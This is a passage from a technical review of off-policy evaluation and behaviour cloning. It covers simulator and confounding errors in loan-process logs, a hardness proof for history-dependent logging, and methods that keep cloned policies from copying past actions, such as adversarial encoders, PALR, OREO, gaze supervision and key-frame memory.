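Branchi and colleagues describe the simulated profits of the existing policy as close to the logged ones, but one simulated profit is more than double the logged figure. In two of the four rows, the simulator's error on the existing policy is larger than the estimated gain from the best new policy. Branchi and colleagues argue that comparing both policies in the same simulator avoids the effect of these errors. This works if the error is the same for both policies, which is doubtful when the new policy chooses activities that the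 bank rarely chose in those situations.

The learned policies' gains over the existing policy were statistically significant across 20 simulations of each policy, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the significance test doesn't account for errors in the simulator, which running it longer would not correct.

The policy and the simulator can also rely on the same false cue. The policy's input includes the last activity and a summary of earlier ones, and the simulator's decision trees also use earlier activities. Suppose the staff mostly called customers who already sounded keen. Calls would then precede acceptance in both parts of the log, so the policy would learn to call everyone, and the simulated customers would accept more often after a call.

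Branchi and colleagues found a different fault by testing policies in a simulator whose rules they had written themselves. One version of their simpler method relied on rare events in the training log as much as common ones, and did worse than the existing policy on three of eight artificial logs. Moderately reducing the value of rarely seen actions made the results much more stable.

### Generating the outcomes that nobody observed

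Other evaluation methods generate only the missing outcomes. Dasht Bozorgi, Dumas and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Treat Business Processes*, used the same two loan logs to learn when a bank should make a customer more than one offer. They fitted a neural network to the log and used it to generate two outcomes at each point in a case, one with the extra offer and one without. They used these outcomes both as rewards to train the policy and as scores to judge it.

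They compared the generated outcomes with the real ones using seven statistical tests, none of which detected a difference. But real outcomes exist only for the decisions the bank made, so the tests can't check the outcomes generated for other decisions. In the invented hospital log, which omits severity, a generator could match the recorded recovery rates exactly and pass every such test, yet still make a helpful drug look harmful. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues acknowledge that their causal method reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it when confounders are missing from the log.

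The concern applies to the loan data. In *SimBank*, De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) note that extra offers are associated with higher acceptance in these two logs, but that nobody outside the field has validated the offers' causal effect. They also warn that simulators built from logs tend to reproduce the old policy and are unlikely to be accurate about actions that depart from it. They instead wrote a simulator of a bank by hand, so it can calculate the true result of every possible decision. This allows a fair test of methods, but doesn't show that a policy that succeeds in the simulator will work in a real bank.

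A simulator with known outcomes can also test the evaluators. De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt (2025) tested outcome generators this way in *ProCause* and found that the usual network design was not always the most accurate. An average of three designs was more reliable. Averaging helps when the designs make different mistakes, but a hidden confounder would bias all three in the same way. De Moor and co-authors call the assumptions behind such estimates, including the absence of hidden confounding, inherently untestable.

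### A log that visits every state and still lacks the answer

Even with no hidden confounder and good coverage of every state, a log can be almost useless for evaluation. Jajoo (2026) proves this in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, using a small grid of two lanes that look identical to the agent. At each step, the agent can continue in its lane, pass through an upper gate that puts it in lane 0, or pass through a lower gate that puts it in lane 1. The final reward is either 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 is 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.

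There are two candidate worlds. If the agent's first action is to continue, it goes to lane 0 in the first world and lane 1 in the second. The worlds are otherwise identical. The policy under evaluation always continues, so its value is 1/4 in the first world and 3/4 in the second. The evaluator knows both worlds and both policies completely, and only has to work out which world produced the log.

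The logging policy picks its first action at random. After that, its choices depend on its past actions:

| Gates passed so far | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Most recently the upper gate | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Most recently the lower gate | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Passing through a gate erases the evidence. The last gate determines the lane in both worlds, so everything the evaluator can observe in that episode is equally likely in either world. An episode of $H$ steps helps only if the agent continued every time up to the final reward, which happens with probability

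$$p_H=\frac13\left(\frac23\right)^{H-2}.$$

The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $(3/2)^H$, even though the log does well on the usual checks. After the first step, the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time, and the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. The table gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the policy's value to within 1/8 with 90% reliability.

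| Steps $H$ | Share of episodes that help | Logged episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8% | 43 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 219 |
| 12 | 0.58% | 1,110 |
| 16 | 0.11% | 5,618 |
| 20 | 0.023% | 28,441 |
| 24 | 0.0045% | 143,982 |

In every row, the required log contains about 6.4 useful episodes on average. The log sizes are calculated for the best possible estimator, which discards every episode with a gate and checks whether rewards of 1 or 0 are more common in the rest. In Jajoo's simulations, this estimator failed in 8.6% to 10.2% of trials, close to the predicted 10%.

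If the evaluator could run the new policy, every episode would be useful. Seven would be enough however long the episodes were, because a majority vote over their final rewards picks the wrong world about 7% of the time. If the old policy still collected the log, but the log also recorded the lane after the first step, four episodes would be enough.

Coverage looked good because the check counted visits to lanes and ignored how the agent got there. If the state also includes the last gate passed, "no gate so far" becomes a separate, rare state. An engineer should check coverage of the histories that matter to the new policy, especially when the logging policy's choices depend on its own past actions.

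Jajoo's result is a worst-case construction in a preprint, and it doesn't show how often real logs are as bad as the two-lane grid's. Jajoo developed the arguments with help from ChatGPT and verified the main proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, so a mathematical error is unlikely.

### Which claims need a trial

A log best supports claims about the policy that produced it, because that policy's average return is measured directly. It can also support claims about a modest change to that policy if the action probabilities were logged, no action depended on unrecorded information, and the effective sample size is large. The second condition is easier to meet when software, rather than a person, chose the actions, because an engineer can record all of the software's inputs.

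An evaluation method should first be checked against the known value of the existing policy. In one of Girard's datasets, the value measured directly was 1.98, while ordinary weighting gave 1.78 and self-normalised weighting gave 2.17. The tutoring software had made its exercises harder over time, so the early records were a poor match for its later policy. When the method's error is about 0.2, as it was here, a smaller claimed improvement is weak evidence that a new policy is better.

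When coverage is poor, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reporting a range for the policy's value instead of a single number, and not deploying the policy until more data is available. But a range that accounts only for random error will still be wrong if there is a hidden confounder.

A randomised trial is needed when the new policy departs from the logged actions for many steps, or when people chose those actions for reasons they didn't record. The trial can be small if the expected effect is large. In the invented hospital, about 90 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level.

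For a single decision, the trial can leave out cases where both policies would choose the same action, since their outcomes can't differ. Where a full trial is too risky, the logging policy can randomise between options that experts already consider acceptable and record the probabilities. Girard and colleagues recommend building this kind of exploration into logging.

A trial also tests whether the action works. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019) reports a field experiment with a recommender system built from process data. The system's predictions were accurate enough, but the intervention it triggered did not have the desired effect.

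## Training methods that weaken the shortcut

An engineer who can't run trials or collect better data can still change how the policy learns from the existing log. Some remedies are of limited use here. De Haan's interventions and Agia's filtering of demonstrations need test runs, and Suau tested the advantage function only on agents that collect their own data. Active sampling works on a fixed log if the log contains cases that reveal the shortcut. Other methods change what the policy's internal representation contains, which inputs it receives, how much weight each step gets in training, or what the policy remembers.

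### Removing the previous action from the representation

Wen and colleagues first measured how much a policy copies its own past actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, on runs of the expert and on runs of a policy cloned from pairs of successive frames. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, so the clone's actions were much more predictable from its past actions. The same pattern held for all six simulated robots.

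Their remedy splits the policy into an encoder, which turns the history into a list of numbers $e_t$, and a decoder, which turns $e_t$ into an action. A third network, the *adversary*, learns to recover the previous action from $e_t$, while the encoder learns to maximise the adversary's error.

In this simple form, the method also removes useful information. In the heating system, the sensor reading matches the previous action in 86% of logged steps, because both usually match the demand. An encoder that completely hides the previous action must therefore hide most of the information in the sensor reading too. The best representation with no information about the previous action predicts only 54% of the logged actions, compared with 90% for the sensor reading.

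Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action $a_t$. The encoder then gains nothing by removing information about the previous action that the current action already reveals. It only needs to remove the excess. The sensor passes this test, because once the current demand is known, the sensor's errors are unrelated to the previous action. The full objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),a_t\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\big)\Big],$$

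where $E$, $F$ and $D$ are the encoder, decoder and adversary, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. The middle term is an *information bottleneck*. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a spread, the decoder receives a random draw $e_t$ from that distribution, and the term penalises every bit that gets through the noise.

For the tests, Wen and colleagues removed velocities and forces from the robots' inputs, so a policy needed at least two frames to infer how the robot was moving. The table shows average rewards over five training runs. Both adversary columns include the bottleneck.

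| Robot | Plain cloning, two frames | Bottleneck only | Adversary, no current action | Adversary with current action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

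Training with an adversary that wasn't given the current action did worse than plain cloning on Ant and HalfCheetah, as one would expect if the adversary removed useful information. When the adversary was given the current action, the method beat plain cloning on all six robots, though the bottleneck alone did just as well on HalfCheetah.

On Hopper, the adversary with the current action but no bottleneck raised the reward from 293 to 683, but it also raised the error on held-out expert actions about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095. An engineer who chose between the two policies by this open-loop error would pick the one with the lower reward.

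The method requires the engineer to know in advance that the previous action is the false cue. It can also remove information that the task needs. Suppose a doctor withholds a drug either because a reading is low or because the patient had a dose an hour ago. When the doctor withholds the drug, a representation that includes the last dose reveals more about the previous action than the current action does, so training removes the last dose from the representation. Wen and colleagues also report no significant improvement yet with camera images.

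### Penalising leaked information directly

*Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) has the same target but measures leakage differently. The paper points out that an adversary may fail to recover the previous action only because it is weak. Adversarial training must also alternate between the adversary and the policy, which can be unstable.

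Their method, *past-action leakage regularisation* (PALR), adds a penalty to the cloning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{clone}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{HSCIC}(\varphi_t,\,a_{t-1}\mid a_t).$$

Here $\varphi_t$ is the policy's representation of the history. The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) looks at steps with similar current actions and measures how far the joint distribution of $\varphi_t$ and the previous action is from what it would be if the two were unrelated. It is zero on average when they are independent given the current action. It can be estimated directly from a batch of examples, without a second network.

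The penalty applies to the representation rather than the policy's output, because a policy that always takes the same action also has no leakage. Seo and colleagues prove that if the representation contains no excess information about the previous action, the chosen action contains none either. Penalising the representation scored higher than penalising the output in seven of eight robot settings.

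The methods were compared on the same logs, with velocities removed for most of the robots, and on an added driving task based on camera images. Each score is an average over five training runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "weighted" column lists scores for a method that gives some steps more weight.

| Task | Frames | Plain cloning | Weighted | Adversary | PALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
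| Hopper | 4 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 74.1 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| Ant | 2 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Ant | 4 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| Lane driving | 3 | 52.5 | 66.6 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

PALR had the highest mean in every row, although its lead over plain cloning on Ant with four frames is negligible. The adversary beat plain cloning in only five of the nine rows, a much weaker result than Wen's. Seo and colleagues measured the leakage on Hopper with four frames and found that the adversary did not reduce it. The two studies used different demonstrations and networks, so the adversary may be hard to train reliably. The bottleneck's earlier gains weren't reproduced either. On Walker2d with two frames, a bottleneck alone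 scored 44.3 at best, below plain cloning.

The comparison favours methods with a tunable strength, because Seo and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each task by testing how well the resulting policies performed in the environment. A purely offline learner can't run such tests. The value of $\alpha$ that minimised leakage did not give the best performance, so the leakage measure can't replace these tests. Seo and colleagues leave open how to choose $\alpha$ from the log alone. On a second driving task, in a simulated town, no method did meaningfully better than random actions.

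### Hiding inputs during training

A simpler approach is to hide the suspected cue at random during training. Mayank Bansal and co-authors trained a driving planner with this kind of *dropout* on the car's past motion.

Suppose a program replaces the heater's previous action with a random setting in a fraction $d$ of training examples. Copying this input then predicts the logged action with accuracy $0.95 - 0.45d$, which falls below the 90% accuracy of predicting from the sensor once $d$ exceeds 1/9. The threshold is the same as for random actions by the controller, but this method doesn't require setting a real heater wrongly.

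The value that replaces the previous action during training must look like a real previous action. If the program instead marks the input as missing, a flexible network can learn to copy the previous action when it is present and use the sensor when it is missing. The previous action is always present during deployment, so the policy still copies it.

Dropout also fails if the cue is spread over many inputs. When Wen and colleagues applied it to the earlier frame, it did worse than plain cloning on five of the six robots. They explain that the original method was designed for a cue in a single input, whereas their robots' past actions could be inferred from whole frames of measurements. If only one of two matching inputs is hidden, a policy can switch to copying the other, as Lee's drone policy did with the measured velocity.

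*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, which randomly hides whole objects in an image without first identifying which one is the false cue. OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a dictionary of 512. Regions that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During behaviour cloning, OREO drops each code with probability one half, along with every region that has it, so the policy can't depend on any one object always being visible.

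The paper gives the score display in Pong as a natural example of such a cue. A policy cloned from ordinary game images played badly when the experimenters covered the display. A policy trained with the display covered played well whether or not it was visible.

The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, a single frame as input and eight training runs per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100:

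| Method | Mean over 27 games | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| Ordinary dropout | 79.0 | 47.4 |
| De Haan's random masks, without test runs | 71.7 | 36.2 |
| OREO | 105.6 | 51.2 |

OREO beat plain cloning in 25 of the games. The median rose much less than the mean, so a few large improvements account for much of the average gain. The raw score rose from 241 to 523 in Enduro but fell from 292 to 181 in Asterix. De Haan's masks did no better than plain cloning once the experimenters removed the test runs, which suggests that the method depends on those runs.

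OREO works best on a cue that occupies its own part of the image, because it masks objects. A mask can't cover a car's speed or a robot's motion between two frames.

### Giving more weight to steps where the action changes

Ordinary cloning weights every step equally, so the few steps where the action changes have little influence. In 2021 Chuan Wen and co-authors proposed increasing their weight. They first train a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. The cloning loss then gives more weight to the steps this network predicts badly, because something other than habit is likely to have determined the action there.

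Mark and colleagues describe the method as giving more weight to moments when actions change significantly, whereas Seo and colleagues describe it as giving more weight to moments when actions are highly predictable from past ones. Seo and colleagues' description is probably a mistake, because extra weight on predictable actions would reward copying past actions.

The heater example shows why the weighting can work. In 4.5% of logged steps, the sensor predicts the logged action correctly and the previous action doesn't. In 9.5%, the reverse is true. The logged action changes in all of the first group and none of the second, so multiplying the weight of steps where it changes by more than 2.1 makes the sensor the better predictor. Spencer's reweighting needed data on the demand, but this method doesn't, because the demand can be inferred from the controller's action.

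Too much weight causes excessive switching. Above a factor of 171, the best predictor switches the heater at every step, even when both inputs agree. The weighting also works only if the operator had good reasons for the logged changes. The idle operator changed the setting at random, so no weight makes a policy cloned from that log follow the sensor. The cloned policy copies the previous setting at any factor below 19 and switches at every step above that.

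In Seo's comparison, the weighted method beat plain cloning on lane driving and on Walker2d with four frames, but did worse in the other seven settings. For the driving task, the method gave the selected steps five times the normal weight. The robots' actions vary continuously, so their moments of change may be less clear than those in driving.

### Showing the learner where the expert looked

People usually look at what matters for their next action, so their gaze can help separate causes from false cues. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving.

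For each image, a program makes a mask $g$ that is bright where the person looked. It includes fainter spots from nearby frames, both earlier and later, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at something before it becomes important. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{clone}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\,\big\|\phi(\psi(o)) - g\big\|^2,$$

where $\psi(o)$ is the output of the network's last image-processing layer, $\phi$ turns it into a map of how active each region is, and $M$ is the number of points in the mask. The extra term encourages activity where the person looked and discourages it elsewhere. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

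Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the policy ignores false cues if the expert's gaze is unaffected by them and the representation can be computed exactly from the gaze. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a policy needs to know more about a scene than where someone looked. Gaze also can't separate two cues in the same place or stop a policy from inferring its own motion from how a relevant object moves between frames.

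They report that the method's improvement over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari, and 76% larger in driving. For example, if the next best method had gained 10 points over cloning in Atari, this one would have gained about 28.

Where recording gaze is impractical, the teacher can point out the relevant objects. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people attach markers to objects and describe what they are doing. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, the learner can tell from a marker on the cup which of the two to reach for. The learner needs the markers and descriptions only in training, but the teacher has to provide them along with the demonstrations, so the method can't be applied to most existing logs.

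### Choosing what to remember

The shortcut is harder to weaken in tasks that require memory, because the policy can't simply discard its history. Mark and colleagues, whose simulated robot had lost count of its button presses, therefore keep only a few *key frames* from that history. Their method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. An engineer specifies which events matter in the task, such as opening a drawer. The model checks once a second whether one has happened, and the program stores the first frame of each event. The policy receives the current observation and the stored frames.

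A robot may fumble in ways that no demonstration contains, but its list of completed events will still resemble those in the demonstrations. The stored frames are also usually several seconds old, so it is hard to infer the last action by comparing them with the current frame.

The comparison below uses four tasks on a real two-armed robot, with the same type of policy network throughout. *Past-token prediction* gives the policy the full history and trains it to predict both past and future actions.

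| Task | Key frames | Past-token prediction | Full history | Current observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Replace a mug in a coffee machine | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Sort and rebuild a stacked puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

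Mark and colleagues describe the average as nearly 70% higher than that of past-token prediction, a difference of 22 percentage points. On the mug task, the policy with the full history matched the key-frame policy once they added enough demonstrations, so key frames mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

The method depends on the engineer choosing the right events and the model recognising them. In the marshmallow task, the model sometimes counted a movement with an empty hand as a handful, so the robot finished too early. Each check also takes 3 to 5 seconds, which caused errors in the mug task when the robot had to make a decision soon after the event. With perfect key frames, success on the mug task rose from 60% to 70%.

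In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) use vision-language models only during training, to mark the parts of past and current images that matter. They train a smaller network to compress the whole history into a short list of numbers from which another network can reconstruct the marked parts. They then freeze the compressing network and train a policy on its output.

The tests covered three simulated tasks with 100 runs each and one real task with 20 runs. The average success rate was 91.5%, compared with 66.8% for a key-frame method inspired by BPP. Planning the next movements took 49 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for the key-frame method and 41 for a policy without long-term memory.

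The key-frame policy usually retained the right information but acted on it poorly. In the drawer task, for example, it sometimes froze while opening the correct drawer. Dashora and colleagues found that it was sensitive to the exact timing of each stored frame. Moderate random shifts in this timing during training improved its performance, and larger shifts reduced it. The compressed memory changes gradually over time, which probably makes the policy that uses it less sensitive to timing.

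These results concern memory in general and don't show that the policy stopped copying its last action. The policy also receives the robot's recent joint positions and could work out its last action from them. Dashora and colleagues sorted failures into memory errors and control errors, but copying could cause either kind.

### Why predicting past actions can also help

Past-token prediction, which Torne and co-authors introduced in 2025, trains the network to keep information about past actions. This seems to contradict the methods that hide past actions, which train the network to remove that information.

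The methods address different faults. Wen's behaviour-cloned robots repeated their previous actions too much, whereas the policies that Torne and co-authors studied made too little use of theirs. Training a network to predict past actions encourages it to keep track of what it has done, without requiring it to copy its last action. Torne's policies also predict long chunks of actions, which makes copying less useful.

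Mark and colleagues' results suggest that past-token prediction helps when predicting past movements requires the same information as choosing the next one. In the puzzle, both require tracking which pieces the robot has already placed. In the drawer search, the arm pulls back both after finding an empty drawer and after failing to grasp the key. Past movements don't distinguish these cases, and policies trained with past-token prediction never succeeded. These scores come from Mark and colleagues' modified version, which trains the image-processing layers on the whole history, so the original might do better or worse.

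Past-token prediction wouldn't help in the heating system, because the previous action is already an input. A network can predict that action without learning anything about the demand, and copying it remains the best way to predict the next one. Neither Seo nor Mark compared a method that hides past actions with one that predicts them on the same tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which is better.

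### Using these methods with rewards

All these experiments trained policies by imitation. The closest to offline reinforcement learning was Seo and colleagues' additional test of their penalty on a decision transformer, which also learns to predict logged actions. The evidence for active sampling is more direct, because Gupta and colleagues tested it with conservative Q-learning.

Hiding the previous action could help a value learner too, judging by the heating logs. In the idle operator's log, conservative Q-learning copied the previous action when $\alpha$ was above 0.084, because the operator rarely did anything else. If the learner's only input is the sensor reading, both settings are equally common for each reading, so the penalty no longer favours either. The learner then learns from the rewards to follow the sensor, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

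In the original controller's log, every action earned 1, so the rewards still don't distinguish the settings. But the controller's action matched the sensor in 90% of steps, so the penalty now favours the sensor. The policy would be right 90% of the time, but the learner would still overestimate its value because it would expect a reward of 1 at every step.
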